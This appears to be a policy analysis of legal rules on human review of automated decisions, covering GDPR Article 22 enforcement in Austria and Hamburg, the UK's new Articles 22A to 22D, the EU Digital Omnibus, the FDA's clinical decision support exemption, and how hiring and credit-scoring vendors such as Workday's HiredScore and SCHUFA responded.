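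Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), applied the SCHUFA test in September 2025 to a case with no human reviewer. On 17 October 2023 a man applied, through a service company, for an electricity and gas contract with the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. Within one minute he received two emails, one welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating.

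The supplier's system had automatically requested a score from KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency. A higher score meant a higher risk. The man said his score was 403, and a later letter from the supplier suggested that it automatically rejected anyone who scored 400 or more. The Datenschutzbehörde concluded that nobody could have checked the data, made a decision and written the message in that time.

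The supplier argued that the rejection had no significant effect, since the man found another energy contract. The Datenschutzbehörde disagreed because he had to spend time and money finding that contract, its terms were worse, and household energy is a basic need.

The authority nevertheless held that the supplier's automation was lawful because it was necessary for entering into a contract. The supplier received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month. Manually checking even 6,000, at half an hour each, would take 3,000 hours a month, or the work of about 18 full-time employees, which the authority considered economically unreasonable. It also thought that asking new customers to pay in advance would probably make the supplier less competitive.

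This reasoning is generous to the supplier. WP251 accepts that very large numbers can make automation necessary, such as when a popular employer sifts tens of thousands of job applications, but not if a less intrusive method would work. The Datenschutzbehörde compared full automation with a manual check of every application, but the supplier could have automated the approvals and had people check only the rejections. If, say, one application in ten failed, these checks would take 300 hours a month at the lower volume, which is less than two employees' work. Checking only scores close to the cut-off, like this man's, would take even less time.

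The supplier also met its duty to provide human intervention after the decision. After the man complained to the company, it reviewed his case and, on 10 January 2024, offered him a contract on less favourable terms. By then he had signed with a competitor, so the review was of no practical use to him, but the Datenschutzbehörde did not hold the supplier responsible for that. It also rejected his argument that review should have been available before the supplier turned him down, on the grounds that people have no reason to contest a decision until it goes against them.

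KSV1870 fared worse, although it argued, as SCHUFA had, that it only supplied information. Its privacy notice said that the business partner alone made the assessment, and it told the man that scores could "support" a decision. These descriptions did not help, because the score had been a decisive criterion and perhaps the only one. KSV1870 could not use the contract exception because it had no contract with the man and had never intended to make one. It also had neither his consent nor a law authorising the decision.

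The Datenschutzbehörde therefore banned KSV1870 from automatically calculating scores about him for use in automated decisions without his consent. The order covers only this man's data, but its reasoning would apply to anyone else whom a KSV1870 customer rejected in the same way. The blog datenschutz notizen notes that the order confirms that a credit agency can itself be responsible for an automated decision.

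The outcome is odd if the purpose is to get a human to look at such cases. The agency that provided the number, KSV1870, breached Article 22, but the supplier that made the final decision without any human did not. KSV1870 now has a strong reason to want its customers to review cases properly, but a customer with enough applications may have no legal need to. The privacy organisation noyb, which represented the man, complained in *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870* that the agency and its customers seemed to pass responsibility for individual review back and forth. After the decision, the agency can no longer pass on that responsibility, but the customer can still automate its decisions.

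### Hamburg: the duty to explain

Both Austrian companies broke the GDPR's transparency rules. A company that makes solely automated decisions must tell people so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The Datenschutzbehörde gave each company four weeks to explain which of the man's data affected the score and how, in terms an average person could understand.

The Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 on 30 September 2025 after it automatically rejected credit card applications. Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, records that the system wrongly rejected applicants with good credit scores and that no human was involved. According to datenschutz notizen, the authority fined the company because it sent boilerplate instead of a meaningful explanation to applicants who asked for one.

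In February 2025, the CJEU clarified what a proper explanation of an automated decision requires. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the case, in which a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. According to the Datenschutzbehörde's summary of the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every processing step is intelligible enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

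A company that buys a score can rarely work this out itself, so it has to get the explanation from the vendor. In its answer to the Austrian man, Unsere Wasserkraft only referred him to KSV1870's list of variables and risk classes, which the Datenschutzbehörde found inadequate. Customers now have good reason to refuse a score that comes without a usable explanation, and vendors have reason to supply one even where nobody reviews the result. The explanation could also help a human reviewer, for example by showing that one disputed bill pushed an applicant over the cut-off, so that the reviewer knows to check that bill.

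### The UK allows more automation

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. UK organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most solely automated decisions, provided they offer safeguards.

| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data | Automation only with contractual necessity, legal authorisation or explicit consent | Automation on any lawful basis except "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes |
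| Sensitive data, such as health data | One of the exceptions, plus explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with contractual necessity or legal authorisation |
| Human involvement | Test in regulators' guidelines | "Meaningful human involvement" in the statute; ministers may specify what counts |
| After the decision | Human intervention and a chance to comment and contest | The same, plus information about the decision |

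The statute defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance that the regulator updated on 31 March 2026, explains what this means ("ADM" is automated decision-making). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
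- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- consider the relevant information behind the decision

The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision about a person, and organisations to record what the reviewer did. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. An employer that reads a random 10% of rejected CVs may find faults in the tool, but it has still made solely automated decisions about the other 90%.

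Human involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets credit limits and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges it, so the limits are solely automated decisions. In another, a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts the manager's involvement as meaningful.

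The lateness example shows a possible weakness in the last criterion. WP251 says the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, whereas the ICO's draft refers to the relevant data "on which the decision was based". A manager who checks only the clocking-in records can confirm that the employee was late on five days but may not learn that the trains were on strike. If a tool makes a mistake because its data lacks something relevant, a reviewer who sees only that data is unlikely to notice.

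Under the guidance, organisations should also consider how much a decision relies on profiling, because a complex profile is hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge. A vendor may therefore find it harder to argue that its customers' reviewers are meaningfully involved if it sells an elaborate personality score than if it sells a simple check of qualifications.

Sometimes a person makes the decision before the software runs, as in the ICO's example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. The software that rejects other cards applies the business's rule without evaluating the customer. By contrast, a lettings platform makes a decision when it analyses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and behaviour to determine whether they may rent. The ICO's test is whether the system evaluates personal information, even if a vendor describes its scoring model as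 a set of rules chosen by its customers.

As of early December 2026, the ICO does not appear to have finalised this guidance, so the criteria could still change. Ministers could change the test more directly, because Article 22D lets them make regulations specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

The UK approach gives employers less incentive to add a human reviewer in name only. An employer that uses ordinary CV data can admit that its tool rejects people automatically, offer them an appeal, and stay within the law. Making a recruiter click 570 times would save it nothing, except perhaps the work of handling appeals. But the employer also has less reason to pay for 100 hours of real reading. More applicants are likely to be told honestly how the process works, but fewer are likely to have a person consider them before they are rejected. Those who don't know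 they can appeal, or who need a job too urgently to wait, may be worse off.

### The EU's unfinished argument over Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The GDPR amendments have not been adopted. They are in a separate bill from the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026.

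The proposal would have reworded Article 22 to say when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would have remained, but a company could have relied on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the decision.

Supporters consider this a useful clarification. Under the present wording, an applicant can argue that automation is never necessary, because a company could always hire more people. In the KSV1870 case, the Datenschutzbehörde had to estimate staffing levels to answer that argument, and another authority might have set a different threshold. A clear rule would spare companies this uncertainty. It could also reduce the number of nominal reviewers, for the same reason as in the UK.

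EDRi (2026), an association of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. This objection is partly about form, since a rule that permits automation "only where" certain conditions hold still forbids it elsewhere. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* makes the stronger point that companies could justify automation more easily whenever a contract is involved. Loans, energy supply and jobs all involve contracts, so the exception could cover much of what Article 22 now restricts. Companies would also lose a reason to seek a compromise, such as having people check only the rejections.

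The amendment would mainly have helped companies that use scores. It would have done little for a company like KSV1870, which has no contract with the people it scores.

The member states' governments, negotiating as the Council, moved to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February. EDRi, which welcomed the deletion, reports that the Council's first compromise removed the Article 22 amendment and its explanatory recital. The Swedish business confederation's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* (Svenskt Näringsliv) called the Council's retreat on the GDPR a step in entirely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the Council because it was set to deliver less reform than the Commission had proposed and to move much of what remained into non-binding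 recitals and regulators' guidance.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the Council's positions on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The deletion has probably survived, since the Council kept its February position on the definition of personal data.

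Other parts of the bill could affect automated decisions even if Article 22 stays the same. The Council's first compromise would let companies refuse access requests if they can show that the person has an "abusive intention". EDRi wants the law to state that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory. Workers who don't yet know how a system works can often make only such requests. According to Turki, a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

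The Council and the European Parliament can start negotiating only once Parliament has agreed its own position. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes a draft report in Parliament that would strengthen privacy protections and roll back some of the measures meant to make compliance easier. Members have also tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking*, so Parliament could still reopen the question of Article 22.

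## How does the FDA's independent-review test shape clinical software?

The test encourages vendors to show clinicians the basis for a recommendation, but gives them little reason to find out whether clinicians check it. Since January 2026, the FDA has been more lenient towards software that recommends a single option, and it accepts that software built on language models could pass the test.

### The four criteria and their value to a vendor

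The exemption from medical-device regulation applies to each software function separately, so one product can contain both exempt and regulated functions. As the FDA explains in its January 2026 guidance, a function is non-device clinical decision support if its developer intends it to meet all four of these statutory criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
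2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

The first criterion rules out any tool that reads X-rays, however clear its explanations are. The FDA does not intend to regulate a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis, but it does regulate a version that also measures the image. A single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a continuous glucose monitor's readings count as a pattern. Vendors therefore have a reason to build tools that work from text and isolated results, even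 where the raw image or signal would be more informative. The third criterion rules out software that advises patients or their carers.

A vendor whose software meets all four criteria avoids the requirements for devices, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale. If the product uses generative AI, the vendor also avoids having to be the first to take such a product through FDA authorisation. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told the publication that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wanted to be the guinea pig.

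The wait for clearer rules could be long. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance only years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A start-up that can sell its product as exempt this year may avoid having to plan a clinical study without knowing what evidence the FDA will want.

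### What a clinician must be able to review

Under the fourth criterion, the developer must intend the software to let a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and must not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

The FDA recommends giving the clinician four kinds of information:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
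- the medical information it needs, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it matters and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, covering the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything unknown, such as missing or unexpected values

Under the FDA's guidance, only the patient's own facts have to appear in the software's output. The developer can put everything else in the labelling, which includes the manual. The guidance is not binding, so developers may choose another approach.

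The FDA warns against information overload and recommends showing the most useful information first, with more detail available on request. A clinician may then see two lines of reasons and a link to twenty pages on validation. A developer may need to watch clinicians use the product to find out whether this layout works. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March meeting for industry, an official says the agency has no specific recommendations on which tests would be enough. The FDA may ask for test results if it doubts that a product qualifies.

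Software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA also expects automation bias to increase when someone has to act quickly. Its examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis or a stroke and then alerts a clinician. A new product that worked like Duke's Sepsis Watch might therefore not qualify as decision support today, even though Duke's developers took care to have theirs treated that way.

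How far ahead a tool predicts affects whether the FDA regulates it, but there is no fixed cutoff in hours. A tool that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can be exempt, while the FDA regulates one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. At the March meeting, the FDA added that some other predictions about the next 24 hours might still be exempt, and that use in intensive care does not by itself make software a device. A vendor could try to stay exempt by replacing an alarm with a list that doctors read each morning. That would give doctors more time to think, but it could delay treatment for a patient who deteriorates at noon.

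The FDA considers how urgent the decision is, but not how busy the clinician is. In its examples of exempt software, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the basis for the advice. The exemption doesn't require hospitals to provide that time. A kidney specialist with six minutes per patient may be no better able to review a recommendation than an emergency doctor, but the FDA would classify their software differently.

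### A tool for end-stage kidney disease

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software reads a patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the medical record, and lists treatment options based on clinical guidelines for end-stage kidney disease. The table shows what this tool provides for each of the four recommendations. The last column lists screen elements and labels that could meet each recommendation, though the FDA does not prescribe a particular design.

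| Recommendation | What the FDA's example provides | Possible screen element or label |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | A clear statement of each; the use is not urgent | A label: "For kidney specialists planning long-term treatment. Not for emergencies." |
| Inputs | The information used, with requirements for data quality | A panel showing each laboratory result, its date and its source |
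| Development and testing | A plain-language description and the names of the guidelines, which describe the studies behind them | An "About" page with each guideline's version and a link to the text |
| Patient-specific basis | How the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria, and whether expected information was missing | A checklist beside each treatment, and a warning such as "No recent potassium result found" |

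The checklist is the part most likely to expose a mistake. Suppose the tool lists a treatment based on a two-year-old laboratory result. The specialist can see the date, order a new test and reconsider. If the tool showed only treatment names, the specialist would have to search the record to find the problem.

The display is less useful when the record is incomplete. Suppose the tool lists peritoneal dialysis, which uses the lining of the abdomen to filter the blood, for a patient whose record omits an old abdominal surgery that makes the treatment unsuitable. If the tool was designed to look for past surgery, it can report that it found no information about any. Otherwise, every item on the checklist will be correct but the recommendation will still be wrong. A specialist who reviews only the screen would miss the scar that an examination might reveal.

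Two other FDA examples show how much can depend on the display. One tool ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks treatments for depression, both by analysing a database of clinical studies. The chemotherapy tool is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression tool does none of this, so it is a device. Its vendor could apparently make it exempt by adding these features, without making its rankings more accurate.

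A third tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but it is still a device because the doctor can't tell what information it uses, whether the developer tested it on independent data from suitable patients, or which variables most influenced its advice.

The FDA's independent-review test depends less on how accurate software is than on whether someone can check its accuracy. The FDA reviews devices because clinicians may be unable to judge their output, and it doesn't review exempt software because clinicians supposedly can. This approach is sensible if clinicians do check the output.

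### If clinicians do not look

If doctors used the kidney tool 1,000 times in a month and opened the checklist in 40 of those cases, the tool would still be exempt, because the test depends on the developer's intention. The fourth criterion does not require the vendor to count how often doctors open the checklist, and a vendor that does count has a reason not to publish the result.

A tool's intended use can depend on more than its label, however. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to consider a generative tool's realistic outputs, user interactions and clinical context, as well as its stated purpose, when assessing whether it is a device. If the kidney tool's vendor hid the checklist behind four menus, or advertised that doctors no longer needed to read guidelines, the FDA would have good grounds to doubt the vendor's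 stated intention. The agency would have a weaker case if the vendor displayed everything clearly and doctors ignored it.

A usability test could show that doctors can find and understand the checklist when asked to, but not whether they open it at the end of a long clinic.

Congress provided a safeguard that doesn't depend on intent. According to a footnote in the FDA's guidance, the health secretary can remove a function's exemption if, after notice and a comment period, the secretary finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The government could use this power against a well-designed tool that clinicians follow blindly, but someone would first have to link patient harm to the unread checklist.

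The American test is much easier to satisfy than the European one on this point. Under the GDPR, a lender whose staff never check what a score is based on has made a solely automated decision, even if its software lets them check. A US vendor can keep its exemption even if its customers never check the basis for its software's recommendations.

### From a list of options to a single recommendation

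The FDA's September 2022 guidance significantly narrowed the exemption compared with a 2019 draft, excluding some software that would have qualified under the draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. The guidance of 6 January 2026 loosened the exemption again.

| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | A device | Still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria |
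| Urgent decisions | Fail the third criterion, and count against the fourth | Matter only under the fourth criterion |
| Medical information | Information that clinicians normally discuss and whose relevance they accept | Clinicians need not commonly discuss it if accepted sources support its relevance |
| Automation bias | More likely with a single output, and greater under time pressure | Greater under time pressure; the passage on single outputs is gone |

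The FDA replaced the new guidance on 29 January, but only to delete leftover references to urgency under the third criterion. Software for urgent decisions is still a device because it fails the fourth criterion.

The concession on single recommendations is a policy of "enforcement discretion". The software is still legally a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements. The agency could reverse this policy without a change to the statute, so a vendor that relies on it has less security than one whose product meets all four criteria.

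The FDA's examples cover many kinds of software. One tool recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another assigns patients with chronic back pain to conservative treatment or a surgeon. A third estimates the risk of death after a lung transplant. *Your Clinical Decision Support Software*, an undated FDA graphic from the earlier period, gives risk scores and probabilities as examples of devices. At the March meeting, the FDA confirmed that its new policy covers a single risk score when providing one is clinically appropriate.

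There is a good case for the change. A risk score is a single number, which a vendor can't turn into a useful list. When only one treatment is suitable, a rule that favours lists encourages vendors to add worse ones, which take time to review and could mislead the doctor. Some lawyers also thought the FDA had gone beyond the statute. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022) argued that part of the 2022 guidance was narrower than Congress intended, and noted that the FDA had dropped its earlier distinction between software that "drives" a clinical decision and software that "informs" it.

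In 2022, the FDA reasoned that clinicians who see a single output are more likely to accept it as correct, and less likely to look for other information, than clinicians who see several options. The FDA's 2026 guidance omits this argument without rebutting it. Experiments are needed to show whether lists of options make clinicians more careful, but the concern is no less plausible now than it was in 2022.

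The condition that only one option is "clinically appropriate" also depends on the tool's judgment, which the clinician is supposed to check. In another of the FDA's examples, a tool may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. If the tool wrongly dismisses a rare disease, that mistake both produces the wrong diagnosis and removes the alternative that might have led the doctor to question it.

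The new policy is therefore easier to defend for long-term risk scores than for diagnoses. A diagnostic tool could reduce the problem by listing the main alternatives it rejected and the findings that counted against each. This would give the doctor something specific to disagree with, without presenting bad options as good ones. The FDA's general advice to show relevant patient-specific information and unknowns supports such a display but does not clearly require it.

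### Can a language model show its basis?

Someone at the March meeting asked how the fourth criterion applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The FDA answered that software using one "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. In its answer, the FDA didn't explain how a vendor could meet that condition.

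The word "basis" is ambiguous because it can mean either the evidence for a recommendation or the process that produced it. In the kidney tool these are nearly the same, because the software displays the guideline criteria it applies. A language model, however, produces its answer through an enormous number of calculations that no doctor can follow. It can also generate an explanation, but the explanation may not describe what determined the answer.

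The FDA's guidance supports both meanings. The agency accepts a summary of the general method, including AI techniques, and does not ask for the underlying calculations. But it also wants the clinician to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. The mammogram tool failed partly because it did not show which variables had influenced its advice. A language model's vendor would find it hard to show this reliably.

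Many products offer citations instead. Suppose a doctor asks which blood thinner to prescribe for a patient with an irregular heartbeat and severe kidney disease. The software recommends a drug and cites a real trial in which the drug worked well. It describes the result correctly, but the trial excluded patients whose kidneys were as damaged as this patient's, so it doesn't support the recommendation here. To discover this, the doctor has to read the list of exclusions, which takes longer than checking that the citation is real.

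Citations are therefore a reasonable basis for general statements, such as what a guideline recommends for most patients, but only part of the basis for advice about one patient. To come closer to the FDA's chemotherapy example, the software would also have to list the patient details it used, point out missing ones, and show how well the patient matches the people in the cited studies. If a language model also generated this comparison, the vendor would have to check its accuracy too.

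Vendors may also struggle to describe the data behind a model. The FDA recommends that vendors tell clinicians enough about this data to judge whether it represents their patients. Hall Render notes that companies that build on another company's general-purpose model may have little insight into its training, limitations or updates. They can test the finished product on suitable patients, but they may not be able to tell a doctor what data the model was trained on.

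The kidney tool does one thing, so its vendor can reasonably label it as not for urgent use. A chatbot is harder to label this way because it might receive a question about cholesterol guidelines and, five minutes later, one about a patient with a severe allergic reaction. A label that excludes emergencies is easy to add, but it will not stop a doctor from asking about one. The vendor could instead build the software to recognise such questions and show a fixed emergency protocol.

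In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to Hall Render, the FDA suggests that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". A disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" may not change this. If the FDA applied the same reasoning to the exemption, careful wording would help vendors less. But the paper concerns only functions that already count as devices, and Covington notes that it does not explain which generative functions do. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces the paper, states that the paper is not guidance and does not propose a policy change.

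This uncertainty affects products such as OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions with citations to medical literature. The FDA had not authorised any generative-AI device by September 2026, so each product of this kind had to rely on the exemption, on the FDA's enforcement discretion, or on not being a device for some other reason. A service that finds and summarises studies has a fairly strong claim to be exempt, but the claim weakens when a doctor enters a patient's details and the service names a treatment.

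The FDA treats general chatbots differently because it regulates software by intended use, and their developers offer them for almost any purpose. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. A doctor could ask a general chatbot and a specialised clinical product the same question and get the same answer, but only the specialised product's vendor had to consider the four criteria. This gives developers a reason to avoid describing their products as clinical.

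*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers, who would have to do the checking, are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices. This argument applies at least as strongly to exempt software, which the FDA does not review before clinicians do.

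### The source-information rule for health records

Another federal rule, from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has required some vendors to disclose information about predictive tools, including tools the FDA does not regulate. ONC runs a certification programme for electronic health records. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, certified systems support care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

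Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score, has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these cover, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks. People in the industry call the resulting document a model card.

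In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the model card requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026, and Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that it eliminates the model cards. The requirement ends on 28 December, along with a related duty for vendors to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

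One of ONC's reasons for proposing to remove the cards was that clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients. Nonalgorithmic agrees that few clinicians read them at the bedside, but cites no figures. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy software, govern its use and monitor its safety. A hospital committee might read a card once before buying a tool and again a year later to compare the vendor's promises with the results. Counting how often clinicians open the card during appointments would miss this use.

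ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. But the FDA exempts some tools from regulation partly because clinicians can read about their data and testing, while ONC dropped a requirement to provide similar information partly because clinicians don't read it. If ONC is right that they don't, general information about an algorithm does little to help a doctor catch a mistake in an individual case. Doctors may pay more attention to reasons specific to their patient, which the kidney tool's checklist gave and the model cards did not.

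Vendors that want the FDA's exemption will still have a reason to describe their data and testing. For other predictive tools, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

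## What have vendors built, changed or relabelled in response?

Vendors of hiring and credit software have added reasons beside scores, redesigned the scores, or described their products as support for a human decision. The link between these changes and oversight law is clearest for SCHUFA, which cut the number of criteria in its credit score to twelve, all published, after the CJEU ruled against it. The link is weaker for review features in hiring tools, which vendors mostly promote as ways to save time or defend against discrimination claims.

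### What recruiters can see and change in HiredScore

Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, sells a screening tool called HiredScore, which compares each applicant's CV with the job description and assigns a grade from A (meets or exceeds the basic requirements) to D (doesn't meet them). In its July 2026 manual, Workday (2026) describes what recruiters can do with these grades.

A recruiter who opens an applicant's profile sees the job description beside the CV, which HiredScore has converted to a standard layout. Selecting an "insight", such as work at a Fortune 500 company, highlights the relevant lines. The original CV is on another tab, so the recruiter can check whether the conversion lost anything.

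The recruiter can also change a grade. If they give a reason, HiredScore displays it in a pop-up note. But they can move a D applicant to the next stage without changing the grade, so a count of changed grades would miss some cases in which recruiters overruled the tool.

Accepting the grades takes less work than questioning them. Recruiters can change grades only one applicant at a time, but they can filter the list by grade, select many applicants and reject them all at once. Workday's instructions for bulk rejection don't include opening anyone's profile. A recruiter could probably reject 200 D applicants in a minute or two.

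HiredScore also has an approval queue. Applicants whom a recruiter shares with the hiring manager stay on the manager's dashboard until the manager advances or declines them with one click. Employers can hide applicants' names, contact details, universities and past employers on this dashboard to guard against the manager's own biases. But the manager sees only the applicants the recruiter shared, so the queue doesn't provide a second review of anyone the recruiter rejected in bulk.

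An employer would not see this problem in Workday's usage reports. They compare the number of days on which someone did anything in HiredScore, such as opening a profile or adding a filter, with the number of days on which that person processed applications in any system. This helps an employer see whether it is getting value from its licences, but a day spent reading 200 CVs counts the same as a day on which the recruiter rejected 200 people at once. The recruiter's home page also shows what percentage of applicants have had the status "New" for seven days, which rewards speed.

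Workday tells recruiters that using the grades is the most efficient way to screen, but adds that C and D applicants may still be a great fit. Its sales document, *HiredScore AI Recruiting*, advertises a 57% decrease in recruiters' screening time. Some of that saving could come from clearer CVs and some from leaving CVs unread, but the figure does not separate the two.

### The reasons vendors give

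On 10 July 2026 Workday announced a further review feature as "coming soon". A language model will check each qualification in the job description against the CV, explain each result in plain language and point to the relevant part of the CV. This could help the nurse whose foreign degree a screening tool failed to recognise, because a recruiter who opened her profile might see "nursing degree: not found" next to the line that names her degree and spot the mistake.

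Workday's stated reasons for the feature are more trustworthy grades, better accuracy and less manual effort. It did not mention a law in the announcement. Five days later, when it announced a feature for deleting applicants' data, it did mention privacy and compliance. Workday is evidently willing to use compliance as a selling point, so the omission is some evidence, though not strong, that it built the explanations for other reasons, because a company can have a legal motive and still advertise convenience.

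Workday's March 2026 datasheet, *Responsible AI with HiredScore*, comes closer to the language of oversight rules without naming any. Workday says that HiredScore does not automate employment decisions or produce recommendations that are "not explainable and logged", but also promises that "decision-making by the solution can be inspected and defended". The two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither would settle how the GDPR treats a particular rejection, which depends on what the recruiter did.

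On its blog, the consultancy Surety Systems connects HiredScore's explanations to growing legal scrutiny of AI in hiring and to "critical compliance requirements". It doesn't identify the requirements, and a consultancy's blog is weak evidence of Workday's reasons for designing a feature.

Another hiring vendor, Cangrade, says in *Workday integration* that every score comes with an explanation and with documentation of "adverse impact" that holds up to scrutiny by the EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Adverse impact means that a tool passes one group, such as women, at a much lower rate than another. This documentation doesn't help a recruiter decide whether one applicant's score is wrong, and the law that the EEOC enforces doesn't require a human reviewer.

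### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA replaced a score that drew on about 250 pieces of data with one that uses twelve, as Huertas explains in the PwC Legal briefing *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The criteria include payment problems, the age of the person's oldest loan and credit card, recent credit enquiries and the person's age. Each criterion earns points, and the total, on a scale from 100 to 999, is simple enough for people to recalculate themselves.

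A published points system makes some errors much easier to find. Someone with no recorded payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled a problem gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. If a debt collector reports a debt that belongs to another person with the same name, and SCHUFA lists it in the applicant's file as settled last week, the applicant loses 164 points. A loan officer who sees the breakdown knows which entry to ask about, which would have been hard to tell from the old system's percentage alone.

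The breakdown helps less if the file lists the debt as unpaid, because SCHUFA then calculates no score. A lender whose software requires a score may refuse the applicant automatically.

None of the twelve criteria concerns income, so an officer who studies only the breakdown can check whether SCHUFA's records are right but not whether the applicant could afford the loan. Although the redesign gives a reviewer better information, it doesn't ensure that the lender has one.

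Some people found the new score no clearer than the old one. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, describes complaints from people whose rating fell although neither their finances nor their payment record had changed. One person in Bavaria had dropped to "good" and called the change neither transparent nor justified. According to SCHUFA figures reported by Huertas, 8% of consumers moved to a lower class and 9% to a higher one. The people who complained wanted to know why the same financial history was worth more under the old method, but the points only show how SCHUFA reaches the new total.

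### What the court rulings contributed

SCHUFA describes its reform as voluntary, but Huertas thinks the CJEU's rulings of December 2023 and February 2025 had made its old approach untenable. German courts also added pressure. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden found that SCHUFA had failed to explain which factors produced a consumer's score of 85.96%. In April 2025, a court ordered a credit agency to pay a woman €3,000 in damages in a dispute over its scores, in a judgment published with the names removed (Gesetze Bayern, 2025).

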